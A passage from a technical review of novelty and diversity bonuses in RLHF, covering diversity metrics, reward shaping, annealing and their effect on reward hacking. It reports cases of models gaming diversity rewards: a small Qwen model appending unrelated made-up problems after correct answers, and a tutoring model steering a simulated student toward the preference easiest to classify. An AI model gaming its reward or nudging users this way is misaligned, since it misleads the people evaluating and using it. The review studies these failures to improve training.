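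Sun and colleagues also randomised the order, so this kind of bias would not favour either method, but it could hide a real difference between them. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala avoided the problem by having GPT-4o rate each set on its own, on a scale of 1 to 5. On 70 pairs of sets, its ratings matched the choices of trained human annotators 80.6% of the time on average.

The human annotators in Sun and colleagues' study saw only 25 prompts per task. Even winning 15 of 25 would be consistent with a true win rate from about 41% to 77%. The annotators also judged only structure and paraphrasing, so they had no reason to check "23/f" or "next fall" against the post.

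### Why errors look like variety

Automatic measures have the same limitation. An n-gram measure that counts new sequences of one to five words scores a typing error as highly as a correct detail. In the middle of a sentence, one garbled word creates one new word, two new two-word sequences and so on up to five new five-word sequences, 15 in total. A correct detail that takes one new word, such as "linguistics", also creates 15.

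Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested 12 measures of variety on short sentences that had to include given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". One set of four sentences described somewhat different situations, including one in which the couple left the dog at home. Another set mostly reworded the same sentence. An inverted SelfBLEU score, on which higher means more varied, wrongly ranked the reworded set higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.49. An embedding measure that estimates how many effectively different sentences a set contains ranked them correctly, with 1.9 for the reworded set and 2.7 for the other.

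They also shuffled the nouns in good sentences, shuffled all the words, and had language models write nonsense. These damaged sets often scored high on measures of wording, because shuffled words form sequences that occur nowhere else. Embedding measures matched GPT-4o's ratings more consistently, on both good and damaged text.

Measures of wording can also miss a real loss of variety. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller Llama against a reward model with GRPO, the number of different answers it gave fell by more than half, but its share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. The larger Llama also gave fewer different answers, but its share of distinct sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%.

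Embeddings handle rewording better, but they still compare answers only with one another. Changing speech-language pathology to paediatric psychology changes the meaning of a summary, so an accurate semantic measure should count the two versions as different. A better embedding wouldn't reveal the error, because finding it requires comparing the summary with the post.

### Counting only good programs

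Some newer measures combine variety with a test of quality. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call the result *effective semantic diversity*. For a set of $K$ answers, the basic version is

$$D = \frac{\text{number of different meanings among the valid answers}}{K}$$

They first applied it to programs, where a computer can check both parts. Each of 108 tasks described only the input, such as a list of number tuples, and left the model to decide what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on every test input.

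Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which 12 are valid, with 9 different behaviours among them. Its score is 9/32, or 0.28. A second model also writes 32 programs, of which 24 are valid, with 12 different behaviours, so its score is 12/32, or 0.38. A larger share of the second model's valid programs are repeats, but it still produces more different programs that work.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models before and after preference training. Ordinary embedding-based diversity scores for code fell, and valid programs duplicated one another more often. But preference training made so many more programs valid that effective diversity rose. The gain was clearest for models trained with reinforcement learning, while DPO models were not clearly better than SFT models. The reinforcement-learning results come from the Tulu 3 family, which was trained with verifiable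 rewards after DPO, so they do not isolate the effect of RLHF. Validity is also easy to achieve, since a program that only returns the length of its input would pass.

### Counting only good stories

For stories, no program can check the two parts. Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality $V$ of each story and the similarity of each pair, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between stories $a$ and $b$ is

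$$d(a,b)=V(a)\,V(b)\,\bigl(1-\text{similarity}(a,b)\bigr)$$

A strange but incoherent story therefore adds little to the total. The table shows averages over three prompt formats, calculated from the published scores for 100 writing prompts. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Stage | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
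| Tulu 3 8B | SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Reinforcement learning | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 50 | 66 | 15.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B | SFT | 62 | 55 | 19.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 90 | 27 | 18.5 |
| Tulu 3 70B | Reinforcement learning | 91 | 26 | 18.1 |

The base models have the most variety, and training after SFT removes about half of what remains. When variety is adjusted for quality, the base models rank last and the later stages differ little from SFT, because quality rose by about half and nearly offset the loss of variety.

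In Shypula and colleagues' story results, effective diversity rose in four of the nine pairs that compare an SFT model with a model after reinforcement learning, and fell in five. These scores don't support the large, statistically significant gain over SFT that the researchers report for stories as well, but they do support the weaker claim that preference training removed little useful variety from these stories.

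Quality enters the formula twice, so a novelty bonus that raises variety by 10% increases effective diversity only if quality falls by less than about 5%. For Gemma-2B on TL;DR, CD-RLHF raised one minus the embedding similarity from 0.30 to 0.33, a gain of about 10%. The other three models gained 3% to 5%, so their quality could fall by only about 2% before effective diversity stopped increasing. CD-RLHF's reward scores were about as high as RLHF's, which is encouraging, but they don't show whether quality stayed within these limits, because reward scores have no natural zero from which to measure a percentage change.

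### The value of another answer

NoveltyBench takes the reader's patience into account. Its *utility* score imagines a user who reads one answer and then asks for another with probability $p$, set to 0.8. An answer earns its quality score $u_i$, from 1 to 10, only if it differs from all the earlier ones:

$$U=\frac{1-p}{1-p^{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p^{\,i-1}\,u_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is new}]$$

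With ten answers, the first gets 22% of the weight, the second 18% and the last 3%. A model that gives the same answer of quality 8 all ten times scores 1.8. If its second answer is different and just as good, the score rises to 3.2, even if the other eight are repeats. Ten different answers of quality 3 score 3.0, so two good answers can score higher than ten poor ones.

The adjustment changes the ranking of real models. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave more than twice as many different answers as GPT-4o but had lower utility (2.81 compared with 3.27). Variety still had a large effect on utility. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had the highest utility of all 20 models, at 4.63, ahead of the 27-billion-parameter version at 3.77. When Zhang and colleagues set the patience to zero, so that only the first answer counted, the larger models did better. All 20 models had already been trained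 to follow instructions, so these comparisons do not show what preference training changed.

Neither part of the score is exact. The quality ratings come from a reward model, which can favour polished answers that contain errors. A classifier decides whether two answers differ. On 100 test pairs, it agreed with human labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. People may also want consistency. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user who asks for the best car may prefer the same recommendation each time.

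Users who want alternatives can often get them without a novelty bonus. On 100 of the prompts, Zhang and colleagues asked three models for a different answer each time, keeping the earlier answers in the conversation. All three roughly matched the variety of eight human writers, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro exceeded the humans' utility score. A bonus is more useful when separate users each ask once, since none of them can see what the others received.

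A novelty bonus should also do better than a higher sampling temperature, which adds variety without extra training. Li and colleagues tested DARLING, which multiplies the reward by a diversity score, against GRPO at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. On NoveltyBench, the models trained with DARLING gave better combinations of quality and variety. In creative writing, the smaller Llama model trained with DARLING did best on originality and avoiding clichés among models with similar overall ratings.

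Even there, some of the variety counted has little value. In the wallet example, the user wanted one shop and no reasoning, but Li and colleagues call the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons. Sun and colleagues changed the temperature only during training, so they did not test whether plain RLHF sampled at a higher temperature would produce summaries as varied as CD-RLHF's with fewer errors.

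## Does the bonus fade, or does it change what the model is trained to produce?

Sun and colleagues expect CD-RLHF's bonus to shrink as the forward model learns to predict text that once looked new. If the bonus fades to nothing, the language model is then trained on the ordinary RLHF objective, whose optimum favours a narrow set of answers, while a bonus that persists keeps rewarding the model for something other than human preference.

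### Three answers and a fixed bonus

Take a prompt with three possible answers. A and B are equally good and have a reward of 2, while C is bad and has a reward of 0. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and β is 0.5. A fixed novelty bonus $i$ is worth 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so the worst answer is also the most novel. With the bonus added at weight η, the optimum becomes

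$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,(r(y)+\eta\, i(y))/\beta}$$

| Weight η | A | B | C | Average reward, not counting the bonus | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 33.3% | 0.2% | 2.00 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 42.0% | 57.1% | 0.9% | 1.98 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 73.0% | 24.3% | 1.51 | 41% |

Without a bonus, the reward almost eliminates C. A stays twice as likely as B only because the reference model favoured A. If a bonus fades completely and training continues for long enough, the model should return to these probabilities, whatever it wrote in the meantime.

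At η = 0.5, the bonus brings the probabilities of the two good answers closer together and barely lowers the reward. But B is now likelier than A, although nobody prefers it, and C is more than four times as common as before. Even this useful bonus changes what the model is trained to produce. A weight of about 0.35 would make A and B equally likely. MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues' correction, would give B the same extra reward as that weight does, but would give C none.

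At η = 2, C's total reward is 4, the same as B's and twice A's. The model gives a bad answer about a quarter of the time, and one good answer has almost disappeared. Two samples are also less likely to differ than with no bonus. A fixed bonus rewards particular answers, so if it is too large, the model just concentrates on a different answer.

### Whitening can keep the bonus from fading

CD-RLHF's published formula for whitening the raw bonuses is

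$$i' = \frac{i-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Say the forward model's errors on three tokens are 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 2 and the variance 2/3, so the whitened bonuses are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Later in training, the forward model has halved all three errors. The mean is then 1 and the variance 1/6, and the whitened bonuses are −3, 0 and 3. The forward model has become more accurate, but the bonus signal has doubled.

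The formula may be a misprint. Whitening is common in RLHF code, is covered in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and usually means dividing by σ, not σ². Sun and colleagues' released code should show which version they ran. With σ, both sets of errors become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the signal neither grows nor fades. This is because dividing by σ removes the overall size of the errors, which falls as the forward model learns. Dividing by σ² makes the bonuses larger when all the errors shrink together. A token can still lose its bonus by becoming more predictable than other tokens.

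In an extreme case, the forward model makes the same tiny error on all the tokens that can earn a bonus, about a fifth of the total. Dividing by σ then gives those tokens a value of 2 and all the others −0.5, however tiny the error. With η at 0.04, the language model earns 0.1 more for any token other than the most probable one, even though the forward model's errors have almost disappeared.

With the KL penalty's β at 0.05, the value used for the Gemma models, that gap multiplies the odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7. Suppose "sad" starts out five times as likely as "abrupt" and both lead to equally good reviews. Training would make "abrupt" more likely until the two were about equal, because "abrupt" would lose its bonus if it became the most probable token. The bonus would then work much like a permanent reward for entropy. This calculation is idealised, because the whitened values change as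 more tokens qualify.

It also assumes that the mean is taken over a whole batch of answers. The paper describes whitening "along the trajectory", which could mean that each answer is whitened separately. The whitened bonuses within each answer would then add up to zero, so no complete answer would earn more from the bonus than another, and a perfect optimiser would reach the ordinary RLHF optimum. PPO is not a perfect optimiser, so rewards for individual tokens could still affect what the model writes.

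The experiments were too short to show whether the added variety lasts. Each model trained for only one epoch, which is about 37,000 posts for TL;DR. In the published training curves for Gemma-2B, CD-RLHF's distinct n-grams kept rising throughout training, while plain RLHF's stayed low after an early drop, so the bonus was evidently still working at the end. Training for several more epochs while recording the raw errors would show whether the bonus fades. Switching the bonus off and continuing with ordinary RLHF would show whether the variety depends on it.

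### A bonus that leaves the optimum unchanged

Reinforcement learning has a way to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. *Potential-based reward shaping* gives every state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds this reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding potential-based shaping rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof shows that these rewards lower the best total reward obtainable after each action in state $s$ by the same amount, the state's potential $\phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best.

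In text generation, the result follows from adding up the rewards over an answer of $T$ tokens:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)$$

All the intermediate potentials cancel. The starting potential $\phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer. If finished answers all have a potential of zero, shaping adds the same amount to every answer's total reward and can't change their ranking. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum with a KL penalty either.

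For example, suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 0 for the prompt, 0.4 after the first token of an unusual answer, 0.7 after the second and 0 at the end. The rewards are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.7. A more ordinary answer with potentials of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0 gets rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. The unusual answer gets larger rewards early on, but the last reward cancels them, so both answers total zero.

A bonus that is certain to leave the optimum unchanged works well for an agent looking for a distant reward, because it guides exploration without changing the goal. In RLHF, such a bonus doesn't solve the problem of narrow outputs, because the optimum stays just as narrow.

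### Does DIVER's bonus meet the condition?

Hu and colleagues claim that DIVER's diversity bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They use the diversity of the text so far as the potential and set the prompt's diversity to zero. The bonus summed over an answer is then $\gamma^T d(y)$, where $d(y)$ is the diversity of the finished answer. They present this as an advantage because they never have to measure the diversity of unfinished text.

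But this total differs from one answer to another. In the example above, the effect is the same as skipping the final deductions, so the unusual answer keeps 0.7 and the ordinary one 0.2. If both are correct, they get the same original reward, but the unusual one gets a higher new reward. So the claim that every optimal policy stays optimal is wrong for this bonus.

The published proof fails at the last token, which it treats like all the others. It subtracts the potential from the best reward still obtainable, but no reward remains after the last token. The proof works if finished answers have a potential of zero, but that would remove the whole bonus.

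The theorem also assumes a constant weight and covers neither DIVER's gate nor its cap on diversity. In the experiments, the weight started at 0.1 and fell during training, and the cap was 0.65.

The gate instead guarantees that a correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a model that could choose freely among complete answers would still choose a correct one. The bonus affects only which correct answer it chooses, which is the purpose of a diversity bonus.

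A real model can't select only methods that will succeed, but DIVER's settings also limit the harm from unreliable ones. The bonus is at most 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A method with no novelty that is right 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.90. The most novel method possible would have to be right 84.5% of the time to match that. GRPO's later standardisation can enlarge such differences, so this limit is only rough.

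### A curiosity reward for learning about the user

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses potential-based shaping to reward a chatbot for finding out what kind of person it is talking to, so that it can adapt to that person. The bonus isn't designed to make repeated answers to the same person more varied.

In the main experiment, a language model teaches a simulated student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities, but the teacher isn't told which. After each exchange, a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters estimates the probability of each preference, and the teacher earns a bonus equal to any increase in the probability of the true one. For example, if the student prefers stories and the teacher asks how they like to learn, the probability of "stories" might rise from 0.5 to 0.8, for a bonus of 0.3. If the next exchange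 raises it to 0.9, the bonus is 0.1. At the end of the conversation, a reward model that ignores the student's preference gives the extrinsic reward.

Wan and colleagues compared several bonuses with ordinary multi-turn RLHF. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred conversations with the teacher trained on each bonus, so 50% means no difference.

| What earns the bonus | Adapts better to the student | Better conversation |
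|---|---|---|
| Rise in the true preference's probability | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Rise in the logarithm of that probability | 74.0% | 57.5% |
| The probability itself, at every turn | 63.0% | 40.5% |
| Information gain, the change in the classifier's beliefs | 74.0% | 33.0% |
| The classifier's certainty, right or wrong | 48.3% | 64.8% |

Only the logarithmic version improved both. Conversation quality was judged with the same instructions used to produce the reward model's training data, so the lower scores in the last column suggest that some bonuses drew the teacher away from the extrinsic reward. In the NeurIPS version, Wan and colleagues also report better personalisation in a recommendation task, and they write in the abstract that the method maintains conversation quality. The results in the table support that claim for the logarithmic version but not for the bonus based on the plain probability.

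Rewarding the probability itself at every turn encouraged the teacher to prolong conversations. If the classifier gives the true preference a probability of 0.9 at each turn, the bonus is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per turn, or 2 over five turns and 4 over ten. In training, conversations grew longer and fewer finished within the turn limit. Rewarding the rise in probability avoids this, because a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4 in total however long the conversation lasts.

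When the bonus rewarded certainty, the teacher could earn it by making the student easier to classify. In one published conversation, the student asks for stories, the teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too", and the student goes along with it. The teacher trained with this bonus adapted better than the ordinary one in 96% of comparisons involving students who preferred hands-on activities, but in only 0.5% of those involving students who preferred stories.

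Wan and colleagues argue that the bonuses for a rise in probability or its logarithm make the optimal policy easier to learn without changing it. These bonuses come closer to meeting the condition than the others, but they still don't meet it. They leave out the discount factor γ, so when γ is below 1, the teacher gets more reward for finding out the preference early than late. The potential also doesn't return to zero at the end. With γ at 1, the bonuses for a rise in probability add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so conversations that reveal more about the student get a larger total bonus. The weight on the bonus was 9, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 added 3.6 to the teacher's reward.

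The results are also hard to explain if the bonus leaves the optimum unchanged. Wan and colleagues say that optimising their extrinsic reward hurts personalisation because it ignores what the student prefers. With the same optimum, a fully trained teacher would adapt to students as poorly as it did without the bonus. The improvement must come either from stopping training before the optimum or from the bonus changing it. Changing it may be desirable here, since most students would presumably want a teacher who adapts to them.

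This bonus also doesn't fade over training. It runs out within a conversation once the student's preference is clear, but starts again with each new student. The students in the main experiment were simulated and had only two possible preferences. Real people are harder to classify and may not want a chatbot to work out their personal characteristics.

### Annealing and constrained weighting

One response to the dilemma is to deliberately reduce the weight of the bonus during training, called *annealing*. Hu and colleagues do this in DIVER so that the model explores early and later uses what it has learned. Annealing ensures that the final stage of training optimizes the main reward, but whether the variety survives depends on that reward.

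In DIVER, all correct answers earn the same reward and there is no KL penalty. Once the bonus is gone, the objective doesn't favour one correct answer over another, so the model can keep the variety it has gained, though the objective doesn't prevent it from losing that variety. In RLHF with a KL penalty, only one distribution over answers is optimal, so annealing η to zero in the three-answer example would eventually bring back 66.5%, 33.3% and 0.2%. Success with annealing in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it would preserve variety in RLHF.

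Developers could make the variety last by using the model trained with the bonus as the new reference model. If its probabilities are the 42.0%, 57.1% and 0.9% from the table, ordinary RLHF with that reference has an optimum of 42.4%, 57.6% and 0.02%. The two good answers keep their new balance, and the bad one almost disappears. However, this depends on A and B having nearly equal rewards, and the KL penalty would no longer keep the model close to the original SFT model.

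*Constrained weighting* adjusts the bonus's weight automatically. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) require an agent trained with a bonus to earn as much task reward as one trained without it. If the agent falls short, the method reduces the bonus's weight. They developed it for exploration in games, where the bonus can help early on but distract the agent later.

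In the three-answer example, a strict version of this rule would not allow any positive weight, because every increase in η makes C slightly more likely. For RLHF, the rule would have to permit a small loss of reward. If developers accepted an average reward of 1.98 instead of 2.00, η could be 0.5 but not 2. They would still have to decide how much reward to give up, but that is easier to judge than a bonus weight because it can be converted into a win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 0.02 higher wins about 50.5% of comparisons. None of the RLHF experiments with novelty bonuses described above used such a constraint.

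A bonus can also be self-limiting if it depends on what the model currently writes, as in methods that compare answers within a group, such as DARLING and DIVER. If each answer in the three-answer example instead earns a bonus of 2 times the share of other samples that differ from it, B's bonus falls as B becomes more common, and training settles at about 55% A, 44% B and 1% C. The fixed bonus with η = 2 gave 2.7% A, 73.0% B and 24.3% C.

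This bonus never fades completely, and it changes the objective, since C is about seven times as common as without it. But the average reward is still 1.97, and two sampled answers differ about half the time. So a bonus can last without distorting the model's answers much, if it rewards differences among current answers and the reward model reliably gives bad answers low scores.

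## Does a novelty bonus make reward hacking worse?

A novelty bonus could make reward hacking worse in two ways. The language model may earn the bonus with variety that nobody wants, such as random text after a correct answer. Or the bonus may lead the model to unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates. But a bonus could also reduce reward hacking. If a model keeps writing in one style because the reward model overrates that style, rewarding variety could lead it to try others.

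### Random text after a correct answer

A clear case of a model exploiting a diversity reward comes from Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), samples $k$ answers to a prompt and uses an embedding network to turn each one into a vector. It then maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha\,\log\det L(y_1,\dots,y_k) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

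The matrix $L$ contains the similarity between every pair of answers, and its determinant is the squared volume that the answers' vectors span. For two answers with vectors of length 1 and a cosine similarity of $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$, which is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5.

Two identical answers make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, so in practice DQO adds the identity matrix $I$ to $L$. It also credits each answer only with what that answer adds to the group:

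$$b_i = \alpha\,\log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

Here $L_{-i}$ is the matrix without answer $i$. Suppose α is 1 and three of four answers are identical. If the fourth is another copy, its bonus is log 1.25, or 0.22. If its vector is at right angles to the others, its bonus is log 2, or 0.69. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one gives these totals.

| Fourth answer | Reward | Bonus | Total |
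|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, same as the others | 1 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| Wrong and unrelated to the others | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Correct, with enough random text to look unrelated | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 |

When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it learned the third strategy. In one example, the model correctly works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then starts on an unrelated problem about the last digits of powers of 5. Gating would not have stopped this, because the final answer is correct. The KL penalty may not have helped much either, because a model that learned from collections of problems may already be likely to follow one solution with another problem.

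They tried to prevent the padding by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the answer. The model then added text that was superficially related to the prompt. In one answer, it correctly calculated that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, then made up and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues write that the padding does not occur when a reward model scores the whole answer, though they don't report how common it was in either case. They therefore used a reward model in their main experiments, even for mathematics. With this setup, DQO's accuracy on GSM8K was close to GRPO's for a single answer (76.3% compared with 76.8%) and higher with ten attempts (91.2% compared with 87.9%).

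A reward model may discourage padding without ruling it out. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies finding that some reward models favour overlong answers whatever their quality. A strong enough diversity term can also outweigh the reward model. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by adding only 0.1 times the identity matrix, which penalises near-duplicates much more heavily. With two answers, the difference in bonus between a second answer unrelated to the first and a copy of it grows from 0.29 to 1.75.

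On Dolly, a set of general instructions, this change raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96 and cut the reward model's score from 6.56 to 3.44. On GSM8K, with α at 2, it cut single-answer accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%. Quality can therefore fall even with a reward model in the objective if the diversity term is too strong, though these figures don't show whether the extra variety was padding.

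A poor measure of diversity also lets a model earn a high bonus with little variety. Consider four points on a line from 0 to 1. If two are at 0 and two at 1, the average distance between pairs is 0.67. If they are evenly spaced, it is only 0.56, although there are now four different positions instead of two. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers:

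- With GRPO, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times.
- With a reward for average pairwise distance, it recommended New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times, and only two other cities.
- With the determinant, it recommended 11 cities, although three of them accounted for 86 answers.

### Searching where the reward model is unreliable

Training against a reward model for too long can make answers worse even as their scores rise, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. As Zhang, Huo and colleagues recount, Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that the true reward declines predictably as an RLHF model moves away from its starting point.

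A novelty bonus encourages a model to write unfamiliar text, and reward models can fail badly on such text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues found that leading reward models can score gibberish above answers written by GPT-5. Sequences of random tokens got very low scores, though, so text doesn't score well just because it is unfamiliar. The danger comes from searching unfamiliar text for whatever scores highest, which is what RLHF with a novelty bonus does.

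Suppose the reward model badly overrates 2% of unusual answers, and 1% of the language model's answers are unusual. With 64 answers per training batch, an overrated unusual answer appears about once every 78 batches. If a novelty bonus raises the share of unusual answers to 10%, an overrated one appears about once every 8 batches, so there are about ten times as many chances for training to reinforce the mistake.

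A model that fully optimized the RLHF objective would give too much probability to answers the reward model overrates, with or without a novelty bonus. Ordinary training may stop before it finds most of these answers, so poor exploration gives some accidental protection. CD-RLHF learns faster, which helps if the reward model is accurate but could bring reward hacking sooner if it isn't.

A penalty on unfamiliar answers, such as caution, targets this risk, but the risk is still mostly theoretical for novelty bonuses in RLHF. The closest evidence comes from Motwani and colleagues, who found that a model's short stories had lower win rates after training with a novelty bonus. Over-optimisation could explain this, but the bonus may also have rewarded odd stories directly, even when the main reward ranked them correctly.

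### When a narrow style is itself reward hacking

The evidence for the opposite hypothesis comes from image generators. Chen, Hu and colleagues (CVPR 2026) describe a kind of reward hacking that makes images alike, which they call *preference mode collapse*. Their reward model, HPS-v2.1, learned from human choices between images and tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, the generator produced an oily, over-rendered image from a prompt for minimalism. HPS-v2.1 gave the image a high score, but the score dropped when the researchers added the word "Realistic" to the prompt.

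Picking such words by hand is slow, so their method, D²-Align, learns a general correction:

1. It keeps the image generator frozen and learns a vector $b$ that shifts the reward model's representation of every prompt. It chooses the vector that gives the frozen generator's images the highest scores after the shift.
2. It freezes $b$ and trains the generator on the shifted scores.

Apart from some rescaling, the published setting replaces a prompt's representation $e$ with $e+2b$. The method contains no reward for novelty or diversity.

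Chen, Hu and colleagues measured variety with 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, styles, layouts or lighting. A generator that draws nearly the same face for different descriptions therefore both lacks variety and fails to follow the prompts. The table compares D²-Align with two methods that adapt GRPO to image generation. GenEval tests whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers and positions.

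| Generator | Training reward model | Style coverage | Variety of lighting and tone | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

The two methods with the highest reward scores had the least variety and followed compositional prompts worst. Correcting the reward model restored the variety, which slightly exceeded the untrained generator's level on lighting and tone. So the reward model's errors apparently caused much of the lost variety in this case.

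This doesn't prove that adding variety would reduce reward hacking. A generator could earn a diversity bonus by making many different overexposed pictures.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that in *GARDO*. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on two automatic rewards. One uses GenEval to check objects, numbers and positions, and the other checks whether an image contains the requested text. Neither is a model of human preferences, so this is not strictly RLHF, but both are easy to hack. Without a KL penalty, the generator trained on the text reward produced readable words in noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

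GARDO changes GRPO in three main ways. It applies the KL penalty only to the images with the least trustworthy rewards, about 10% of the total. It identifies them by comparing how an image ranks on the training reward with how it ranks on two other reward models. GARDO also replaces the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the generator. Finally, it adjusts an image's *advantage* $A$, the amount by which its reward beats the group average, according to its distance $d$ from the most similar image in the group:

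$$A' = \begin{cases} A\,d & \text{if } A > 0 \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two good images both have an advantage of 1, but one is 0.1 away from its nearest neighbour and the other is 0.3 away. Their new advantages are 0.1 and 0.3. An image with a below-average reward gains nothing from being unusual.

He, Ye and colleagues trained GARDO with and without this diversity term. Each cell in the table gives the score on the training task, the score from HPSv3 and the diversity of the images. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

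| Training | Objects and positions | Requested text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 / 9.70 / 21.84 | 0.58 / 9.70 / 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 / 6.73 / 15.60 | 0.93 / 8.11 / 18.15 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on all images | 0.81 / 10.17 / 21.73 | 0.86 / 9.89 / 21.32 |
| GARDO, no diversity term | 0.95 / 8.61 / 19.98 | 0.91 / 9.22 / 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.95 / 9.27 / 24.95 | 0.92 / 9.75 / 21.60 |

The diversity term raised the HPSv3 score on both tasks without lowering the task score. It recovered about 60% of the quality GARDO had lost on the first task and all of it on the second. This is the best direct evidence that a reward for variety can reduce reward hacking.

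These results call for caution. The table has no error bars, and on the text task, two other measures not used in training, PickScore and ClipScore, did not change. GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty also had higher HPSv3 scores than GARDO, although it learned the tasks less well.

The diversity term may also help for a reason unrelated to variety. The distances between images are usually well below 1, so the published formula reduces every positive advantage, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying the advantages of diverse images. Weaker rewards for good images alone could limit over-optimisation. Multiplying all positive advantages by the same constant instead would test this.

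He, Ye and colleagues also removed the division by the standard deviation, which had magnified noise in the reward, from GRPO without a KL penalty. HPSv3 scores rose slightly, from 6.73 to 6.91 on the first task and from 8.11 to 8.32 on the second, and diversity rose too. DARLING also omits the division, which could explain a little of its improvement over GRPO on text.

### Labels for novel answers

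In classical exploration, an agent that enters a new room gets a reward only if the room contains one, so it can learn whether the visit was worthwhile. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is frozen before reinforcement learning begins. When the language model writes something new, the reward model estimates how much people would like it, and nobody checks the estimate.

Suppose an ordinary answer should score 1 and does, while an unusual answer should score 0 but scores 2. If the reward model is frozen, training keeps making the unusual answer more likely. If people compare the two answers, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will choose the ordinary one 73% of the time. Retraining the reward model on these choices should move the unusual answer's score below the ordinary one's. Training also makes an overrated answer more common, so it appears in more comparisons, which tends to correct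 the mistake.

*Online* RLHF works this way. In each round, the model writes new answers, people or another model compare them, and the comparisons become new training data. As in classical exploration, novelty is useful here because an unfamiliar answer gives developers new information.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show that sampling answers without a bonus can be very inefficient. They consider a prompt with only two possible answers and a reference model that almost never gives the better one. If the model never writes the better answer, nobody can label it. They prove that for some reference models, online DPO has a fixed chance of staying clearly below the optimum for

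$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, with one comparison in each. With β at 0.05, this is only about 6 rounds. At 0.02 it is about 260, and at 0.01 about 134,000. Since they chose the reference model to make learning difficult, real models may do much better.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i)$$

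The answers $\tilde y_i$ come from the reference model. In each round, a labeller compares one of them with an answer from the current model. Training minimises the loss, so the extra term lowers the probability of typical reference answers and leaves more probability for other answers. For example, cutting an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the loss by 1.6α. If the new answers are worse, training on the next labels makes them less likely again.

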